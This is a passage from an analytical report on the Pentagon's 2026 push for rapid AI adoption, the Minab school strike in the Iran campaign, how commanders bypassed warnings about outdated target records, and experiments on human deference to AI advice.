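The board's effect on testing depends on how officials read an ambiguous sentence. Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. Literally, this means removing whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes testing sound like one of the obstacles. Hegseth's speech was also ambiguous. In an official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez reports that Hegseth said barriers in these areas were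 now "operational risks". He also promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", which an officer who wanted another month of tests could reasonably think applied to him.

### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth asked the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...", but he did not define "alignment".

In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Misaligned targeting software could learn to propose whatever resembles past targets, even when the commander's guidance has changed. If Hegseth meant alignment in this sense, he was telling commanders to accept software that sometimes does something other than what they want.

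In office language, "alignment" means agreement between plans or departments. Hegseth used the word this way elsewhere in the memorandum when he told the CDAO to make sure existing AI policy "aligns" with his directives. If he meant the same here, the line is ordinary management advice not to wait until every office agrees. The surrounding sentences are about learning speed and adoption rates, which fit either meaning.

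Under both readings, Hegseth set no limit on where the trade-off applies. Accepting more risk makes sense for software that drafts memos, because a person can correct a bad memo. His sentence also covers software that proposes people to kill, and a commander would have to decide without guidance whether he meant to include it.

### GenAI.mil

The best evidence of how such orders reach staff comes from GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's employees access to commercial AI models. Hegseth launched it on December 9, 2025, with a version of Google's Gemini. According to Arroyo (2025) in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, he told staff to start using the site immediately and wrote that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day".

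The services passed the message on within weeks. By early February, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, and a Navy spokesperson called it "the mandated platform". CDO Magazine gives April 30 as the Navy's deadline for switching. MeriTalk reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink repeated Hegseth's phrase, writing that "we are becoming an AI-first force". No unit is known to have a usage quota, and no known rule ties officers' evaluations to their use of AI.

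Usage figures have been less consistent. In September 2026 a senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The adoption rate is 57 percent by the first count and 17 percent by the second. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported 1.5 million daily users in June. The day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) relayed a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. Officials were probably counting different things, which is a serious flaw in a measure that steers funding. None of these counts measures how often the software's answers were right.

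Service members who talked to reporters in GenAI.mil's first days had mixed feelings about it. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, a senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit complained that the tool had been "shoved into our face" without training. He said, "I don't feel forced to use it", and had decided not to until someone told him what to use it for. An infantry corporal had used it to write standard procedures for his company and got "a lot of kudos" from superiors. The corporal also said he would not want officers to let AI make decisions for them.

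The corporal's story is a small example of a unit giving someone status for using AI. The Air Force leader's story shows that a subordinate could ignore an order from the secretary of defense, at least for a week. But both men were talking about office work, a month before the January memorandum, and no comparable account from a targeting cell in 2026 has appeared.

Training has lagged behind use. A year after the launch, a Pentagon training board was still working on what an official called "very basic" requirements, according to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026).

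### From the memorandum to a targeting cell

An order to adopt AI could take six steps to reach an analyst who is reviewing a target. There is good evidence for the first few steps but none for the rest.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Hegseth tells combatant commanders to appoint an AI lead and choose three projects | Documented |
| 2. The CDAO measures use and speed, and funding follows the results | Documented as an order, but the measures are not public |
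| 3. The services repeat the message to their members | Documented for GenAI.mil, which people use mostly for office work |
| 4. A command sets goals for use or speed at the headquarters below it | Inferred |
| 5. The head of a targeting cell concludes that superiors want heavy use and quick approvals | Inferred |
| 6. Analysts question fewer proposals, or keep using software they would otherwise have switched off | Inferred |

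Some signs point to a link between the third and fourth steps. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the team behind the platform's adoption was streamlining work for XVIII Airborne Corps and the 82nd Airborne Division. Both are combat organizations, but the description does not mention targeting. Mazol said the department would also put the newest commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, where targeting staff do much of their work.

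The last step in this argument depends on what the CDAO measures. A count of users would not push anyone to approve a bad target, because an analyst who rejects every proposal from the Maven Smart System is still using it. A measure of speed could, and Hegseth ordered "operational cycle-time metrics" for all seven leading projects, including Agent Network. If cycle time means the time from detecting a target to striking it, every pause to recheck a building makes the figure worse. But it could also mean the time between software updates, a measure analysts would hardly notice.

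Hegseth hoped that measuring use would create a kind of market in which good tools win funding and bad ones lose it. Soldiers who switched off a failing algorithm, as some in XVIII Airborne Corps did, would then be providing useful information, but only if they were free to stop using it. The Navy has mandated GenAI.mil, and the Air Force is retiring its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, although a defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because the replacement could do less. Because people use a compulsory tool on orders, high use is little evidence that the tool is good.

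The pace of updates is a more practical problem. Hegseth wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, which would give troops better software sooner. But if a model arrived the day after one of XVIII Airborne Corps's 90-day accuracy checks, troops could use it for almost three months before the corps checked it. Operators learn by experience which mistakes a system tends to make, and a new model may make different ones. The corps could avoid the delay by testing each new model on arrival, provided nobody treats the test as a blocker.

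### Directive 3000.09 and the commander's approval

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current version unless the Pentagon has issued an update due in September 2026. It says that weapons with autonomous functions must pass realistic tests and have displays that trained operators can understand. The services must also certify that operators have learned to exercise judgment. These rules address several of the problems Patriot crews had in 2003. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

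Targeting software is mostly exempt from that senior review. The directive applies only to weapon systems, which may exclude a program that only ranks targets at a headquarters. If officials treated such a program as part of a weapon, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, a category that is exempt from the review. That category includes systems that find possible targets and show them to an operator, as long as the operator decides which to attack.

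In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text does not use that phrase, and it permits autonomous weapons. The official also said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. Operators therefore have a reason to be careful, but they are also answerable for proposals that their superiors may have wanted approved quickly.

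The directive allows the deputy secretary to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, and the directive's requirements are policy rather than statute, so in principle the board might be able to waive the directive's testing rules. There is no report that it has tried.

Hegseth also declared in his speech that the days of "equitable AI" were gone, but "Equitable" is one of the ethical principles that the directive applies to AI in weapons. Under that principle, the department promises to "minimize unintended bias". Hegseth was attacking diversity programs, but unintended bias also covers errors such as those that Lavender's training data may have caused. Officials who dropped the principle to satisfy him would weaken a safeguard against misidentifying people.

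Doctrine offers a broader protection, since Army headquarters in a joint operation follow the joint targeting cycle and the January memorandum does not give software the commander's authority to approve targets. However, the April 2026 revision of the doctrine reportedly allows AI a larger role.

Of the four conditions for a real refusal, these rules help most with authority and somewhat with access to the evidence. Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and does not protect an operator who refuses. A commander could comply fully with the directive and still praise only the fastest cell.

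### NSPM-11

President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. It replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption, with fewer layers of review before deployment.

For targeting, the main change was an order to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, but it has kept expanding its work on autonomy. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term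 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Small Wars Journal predicts that the update will loosen the rules for non-lethal or low-risk systems and keep a human in the loop for lethal ones. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon system widened to include the kill chain itself. Depending on its wording, the wider definition could bring targeting software under the directive's testing and training rules for the first time.

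Trump gave testing firmer support than Hegseth had. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires rigorous testing of AI systems, so a commander who wants time for tests can cite it. It also gave officials 120 days to propose standard test methods and develop a training curriculum on AI's limitations.

Its section on accountability makes commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and for protecting Americans' privacy. The section does not mention strikes. Commanders remain responsible for strikes under the law of war, but Trump added no new duty to check a target that software proposes.

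Some members of Congress thought the timetable reckless. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. He also asked, with good reason given the Patriot shootdowns, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. By July a Senate panel had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

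### The dispute over speed

Supporters of faster adoption believe delay leads to deaths. Trump writes in NSPM-11 that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. He blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and says rivals are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham.

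Neither Trump's memorandum nor Hegseth's estimates how many lives have been lost to slow adoption. Earlier cases still support the argument that delay leads to deaths, such as the shortage of analysts under General Votel and the altitude indicator missing from Aegis. Hegseth's order to collect operators' feedback "within days not years" is close to Ding's remedy of involving users early. Offices also rarely give up procedures voluntarily, as the armed services' early resistance to Maven showed.

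Critics fear that the department will treat adoption as an achievement in itself. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Washington privacy group EPIC, says that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC is mainly concerned with civil liberties, but the same objection applies to targeting. A headquarters can count AI users far more easily than wrongly chosen targets, and officials who see only the number of users will tend to reward wider use. The department was also cutting the staff who worked on protecting civilians.

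In the Patriot case, the Army already knew from tests about the fault behind the Tornado shootdown, so more testing would not have helped unless commanders acted on the results. Less testing would have been worse, because the Army could not have warned crews about a fault it had not found. Speed also helps only if the department uses it to fix the faults that tests reveal.

The orders' effect on targeting cells depends largely on what the CDAO decides to count as "mission impact". If it counted both the number of people who logged in and the bad proposals that analysts caught, a targeting cell could improve its figures by rejecting them.

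## The Iran campaign of 2026 and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel attacked Iran fifty days after the date of Hegseth's January memorandum. On the first morning of the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, a US Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Most of the dead were children. American records still listed the building as part of a naval base. In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about the age of such records because they wanted targets quickly.

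### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. That is about 42 targets an hour on the first day and 18 an hour over the month. Israel announced targets at a similar rate, 36 an hour, at the start of the war in Gaza. All three rates are far below the 1,000 decisions an hour that XVIII Airborne Corps hoped to reach.

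At 42 targets an hour, a hypothetical team of ten reviewing the first day's targets as they came up would have had a little over 14 minutes for each. But in a planned campaign, staff can review bases and other fixed targets before the strikes begin, so for Minab the time that mattered was the run-up to February 28. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a Turkish news site's summary of the CNN report, describes officials and analysts under intense pressure to update thousands of target records.

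A short delay might have been enough to check the fixed sites against recent imagery. If each check takes half an hour, fifty analysts working ten hours a day could check 1,000 sites a day, or 13,000 in 13 days. The time per check and the number of analysts are guesses, and the analysts also had to track moving missile launchers. But the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack, so their leaders could have made time for the checks by waiting or by starting with fewer targets.

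Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz, although a daily count of targets hit would have looked excellent for much of that time.

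### Maven's part

Commanders planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, which they can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By then the system included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A New York Times article, which also appeared in Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, describes a narrower role in which Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets.

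The two descriptions are compatible if "suggested" means that the software sorted and ranked sites already in the military's databases. A commander who asked for naval bases in southern Iran would have received whatever the databases listed as naval bases, including any that had since been converted to other uses. This is a guess about how staff used the system. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that the system's exact use in Iran was unclear, and the Pentagon has disclosed little since.

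### From naval base to school

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which were lawful targets. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field covered part of the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school had also had a website or other online presence for years. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard.

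A clinic on the base went through a similar change. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by about 2024, and local media reported its opening in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The attack also hit the clinic, so an isolated mistake about the school seems less likely. The planners may have been using outdated information about the whole base.

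That picture came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Its main target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The DIA is years late in replacing it with a more automated one, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). In 2020, Congress's Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

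The agency had also given most of its attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. Iran's navy became a top priority only when President Trump decided to destroy it to protect shipping. The military suddenly depended on a part of the database that had been neglected for years.

One analyst noticed the changes in Minab and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the database. No account mentions anyone discouraging the analyst, and even a unit that welcomes doubts can lose them if its software has no place to record them where commanders will see them.

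The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had been visible from space for three years. An attentive reviewer could have seen a separate compound even in the old image, so the imagery's age cannot fully explain the strike. Perhaps reviewers saw a naval base because they expected one, or nobody looked closely because the record already had a label.

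### The bypassed warnings

Both MIDB and MARS displayed notices that staff had to update the Iranian target information before using it. The notices appeared inside the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* quotes CNN's report that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". A senior officer had to approve each target before it could go on a strike list. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders approved the lists despite the notices.

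CNN's Cohen repeated the finding nine days later in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

In CNN's first report, as summarized by China's state news agency Xinhua, the three sources said that Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets, both in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and the intelligence analysts coped by first updating the records of "high-level" targets, which were missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that directly threatened American forces. Many lower-level records were not updated, and some contained information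 that was ten years old.

This order of work made sense for protecting American troops, since a launcher's position can be out of date within hours, but less sense for protecting civilians, since a building's use can change over ten years. It also meant that planners treated the Minab base as important enough to hit on the first day but not important enough to recheck. Because the base could not move, commanders could probably have postponed that strike until somebody had looked at a new photograph.

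The commanders may have had a partial excuse. If the systems marked most Iranian records as old, the warning did not help anyone identify the record that concealed a school, and people learn to ignore an alert that is nearly always on. But warnings on most of the list would have been a good reason to ask for more analysts, more time or a shorter list. CNN's sources did not say how many flagged targets the commanders approved.

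The commanders relied on a computer record, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, but here the computer also displayed a correct warning about the record. People with the rank to act on that warning overrode it to save time, so automation bias describes this decision poorly.

### February 28

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who said people would normally have reviewed a target like this again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did, or whether Central Command requested vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

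Three missiles hit the compound between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during morning classes. According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 students were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and the third probably landed nearby. Investigators would need to establish whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes or whether the crew had programmed all three missiles in advance.

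Counts of the dead differ:

- Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182.
- Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and could match some of them with details on body bags and caskets.
- Iranian health officials reported more than 165 dead and nearly 100 wounded, according to ProPublica.
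- A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- The Los Angeles Times estimated 120 deaths, but counted only children.

The higher totals come from a government that was at war with the United States and had reason to publicize the strike. The UN's figure is 25 lower than state media's, but it still supports describing Minab as one of the deadliest American mistakes in decades.

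### Who could have stopped it

Several people or offices could have kept the school off the list, some of them years before the war.

| Who | What they could have done | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DIA | Correct the record after 2016 | The record still showed a military site in 2026 |
| Central Command's targeting officers | Check old data against current imagery | They created the coordinates from the old data |
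| Military lawyers | Ask how old the intelligence was | No account of their review has appeared |
| Senior officers approving the list | Refuse targets that carried a warning | They bypassed the warnings, according to CNN |
| The responsible commander | Request vetting | Unclear |
| Pentagon leaders | Accept fewer targets or a later start | They pressed for targets, according to CNN |

The account of the coordinates comes from The New York Times (2026). The Times also reported that intelligence officers are supposed to verify older DIA data with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for military imagery. Central Command's officers therefore had a standard procedure that could have caught the mistake. The lawyers were less able to catch it. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the old record would not have revealed the error.

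By CNN's account, the analysts were short of time, but evidence of the school was available. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. The approving officers also had the authority to refuse. They differed from the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's junior targets, who had little basis for rejecting any particular man.

Nobody has reported what would have happened to an officer who held back the list. CNN's sources described insistent demands for targets but no threats, and they mentioned no one who objected and lost a post. An earlier episode may still have affected the DIA, the agency responsible for the database. In 2025 it assessed that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, although Trump had said they had. The assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Cohen does not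 establish that the assessment was the reason, but DIA analysts could easily have concluded that unwelcome findings put their superiors' jobs at risk.

CNN's account of the bypass is plausible and specific, but it depends on three anonymous sources. Xinhua, Harici and The New Arab repeat it without adding confirmation, and Common Dreams also relied on CNN. Other news organizations have confirmed the outdated record through their own sources, but not the decision to ignore the warnings. The only independent support for the claim about pressure is a more general comment by Noah Sylvia of RUSI, who said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo had put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. Sylvia was commenting from outside the military in March, four months before CNN's report.

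CNN's reporting also affects the legal case against commanders. Just Security, working from the preliminary findings, thought a war crimes case would be weak without evidence that commanders had been specifically warned of the mistake. CNN described a general warning that records were old, not a specific warning that one building was a school. Failing to recheck the records could still count as dereliction of duty under American military law, since that offense does not require intent to hit a school. The UN mission, however, cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

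### The cuts to civilian protection

By then, Hegseth had removed most of the staff assigned to look for civilians in places like Minab. The Pentagon created the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program in 2022 and assigned it around 200 people, about 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90 percent of the program was gone. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. An official told NPR that commands were also paying for analysts from their own budgets.

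The former personnel said that with a full staff, the work on Iran would have begun months before the war. Advisers would have mapped where civilians lived, worked and gathered. They would also have updated the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other places the military must not attack. It is not known whether the Minab school was on the list, but public maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013.

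A full team might well have prevented the strike, because its members would have been looking for schools while the target planners were looking for naval bases. A single search for schools in Minab could have revealed the conflict with the database. But the wrong record also went uncorrected during the program's best-staffed years. According to the Daily Herald, Wes Bryant, who joined the center in 2024, recalled that it was still discussing updating the no-strike list. Advisers would also have had to persuade commanders who, if CNN is right, were ignoring warnings already on their screens.

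Opponents of the program argued that the laws of war and ordinary targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. Those procedures included an instruction to recheck old intelligence, but they did not help at Minab because commanders could set the instruction aside.

Officers could also infer from the cuts what Hegseth valued. A month after taking office, he fired the services' top military lawyers, and he has called such lawyers "roadblocks". Soon after the war began, he complained of "stupid rules of engagement". But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a hearing in 2025 that he wanted to make the program's ideas "part of our culture". An officer preparing targets in February 2026 thus had a commander who publicly supported civilian protection and a defense secretary who was dismantling it. No published testimony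 establishes which of them influenced the targeting staff more.

### People, software or old data

In March, soon after critics began to blame AI for the strike, Semafor published an article by Albergotti that made the case that people were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the Minab base had probably been on a target list the United States had built up over decades, and that the analysts who maintained the list had missed the school or failed to record it. Albergotti wrote that the military at that time used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

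This fits the later evidence about the database, but the sources were often describing how targeting normally works rather than how it worked that week. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is probably true if someone had told the system to search. Central Command already had a language model and access to computer vision when it attacked Minab, and neither prevented the strike.

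In its September investigation, Bloomberg put more of the blame on the use of AI. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

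Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets on its own. This is consistent with Bloomberg's reporting, because a person can select a target that software recommended. If Maven did recommend the site, a reviewer would have seen a ten-year-old classification presented as a current proposal. Just Security raises the concern that software can make an old error look like sound analysis.

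The published accounts do not make clear what "heavy reliance" on Maven meant in practice, because they include no testimony from anyone who reviewed the Minab target. Reviewers may have trusted the target because Maven proposed it, which would be automation bias. Or the staff may have relied on Maven to produce a very long list and then lacked the time to check it.

Old data can cause such a strike without any AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. In Minab, old data explains why the school was in the database as a target, but not why it stayed on the list after commanders had received notice that the information was old. The military also had a procedure and current imagery that it could have used to catch the error.

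Haste explains that better than any property of the software. AI most plausibly contributed by increasing the number of targets. A staff that uses software to plan 1,000 strikes for one day will draw on more old records than it could have handled by hand. If there had been only 200 targets on the first day, planners might have left out a low-priority base, though they might also have kept it, given how much Trump wanted to destroy Iran's navy.

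The inquiry could answer much of this from Maven's records, which might show when the Minab site entered the strike list, how the system ranked it, how long anyone looked at it and who dismissed the warning. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but the inquiry still needs to establish what that person had seen and how much time they had.

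### Central Command's new checks

After the strike, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more publicly available information and has tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

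A specific alert, such as one saying that a public map shows a school at these coordinates, would be much harder to dismiss than a general notice that a record is old. This is an improvement if the software produces such alerts reliably. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an error it flags could reappear in the next list unless somebody fixes the record.

The tighter refresh procedures matter more, because in February the military already had a warning and commanders ignored it. A rule that kept a target off the list until someone had refreshed its information would have protected the school, but it might not have if any senior officer could waive it under pressure. The published descriptions leave out who may grant exceptions, whether they must give a reason, and whether anyone counts the exceptions afterward.

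Commands would also need more targeting specialists. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both statements can be true, because a command with too few specialists can still attack fewer places and verify the intelligence on each.

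### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that American forces had hit the school. Trump nevertheless told reporters on March 7 that the strike was "done by Iran". On March 11, The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that American forces were responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named.

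Investigators interviewed the service members involved, and the general submitted findings to Central Command in April. Cooper told Congress on May 19 that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. An Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by the summer the administration had still neither accepted blame directly nor released any findings.

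As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The military almost always takes this step after a notable strike. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control" and that its leaders feared another embarrassing DIA report like the one on Iran's nuclear sites. A US official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

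The official's reasons are credible, since an investigation into a wrong database entry has to go back at least to 2016. But they do not explain why Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while its forces were still striking Iran. According to Cohen's sources, commanders could have used the material to avoid repeating the mistake. The Israeli army reportedly lost the same kind of information in Gaza when it stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants.

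Members of Congress have asked for the findings several times. More than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March about the role of AI in the Iran strikes. In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what went wrong, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. When asked that week whether he would release the report, Trump said he would have to speak to the generals and that he did not think "there can be a conclusive report".

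At the September 16 congressional hearing, Oliverio reported, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike partly supports this warning, because American procedure required a senior officer's approval and, by CNN's account, the officers gave it without the recheck that their own systems called for. But people can approve an unchecked target at any speed and with any software, so the strike is at least as much an argument for making the recheck compulsory as for limiting AI.

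On October 23, almost eight months after the strike, EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

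## Experiments and surveys on deference to machines and to superiors

At Minab and in Gaza, the people approving targets had targeting software, superiors demanding results and little time. Because all three were present, nobody can tell from news reports how much each one mattered. Experimenters can change one and hold the others constant. So far, they have mostly studied deference to machines and deference to superiors separately. Their participants have more often been students, cadets and members of the public than people who approve strikes.

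### Identifying aircraft with advice from AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of a military airplane and used the shape of its wings and tail to identify it as their own country's or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

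Participants also answered questions about their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Participants' reliance also varied with the difficulty of the round, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

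Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not train anyone, so this curve may partly reflect other differences between people who know AI and people who don't. If people do move along the curve as they learn, a short introductory course could make a wary analyst over-reliant, which would matter to a headquarters that adopts targeting software within a few weeks.

They defended using members of the general public as participants by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently from anyone else. A later experiment with future officers gives some reason to doubt that.

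### West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The rate in the third row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI. The rate covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see all the features they needed.

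| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than people | −7 points | +27 points |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the comparison group, possibly because they were better at the task. The comparison group scored 52 percent, little better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not explain all of the difference.

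A bigger problem is that the comparison group answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after more than two years of public experience with ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task itself did not change and that the average person still knows little about AI. But experience of AI probably changed most in those years among young, university-educated people. The cadets also all attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The experiment therefore cannot prove that West Point's training made the difference, as the researchers acknowledge. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

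The cadets did know more about AI, with 33 of the 236 answering both of the survey's quiz questions on it correctly, compared with 25 of the original 9,000 respondents. Because so few of the original respondents did so, very few people with proven knowledge of AI contributed to the well-informed end of Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser. These figures are probably too high. The cadets had 516 such rounds, and the AI should have been right in about 258 of them. The researchers counted 229 rounds as rejections because the AI was right and the cadet did not switch answers. But cadets usually identified the airplane correctly by themselves, so in most of those 229 rounds they would already have agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

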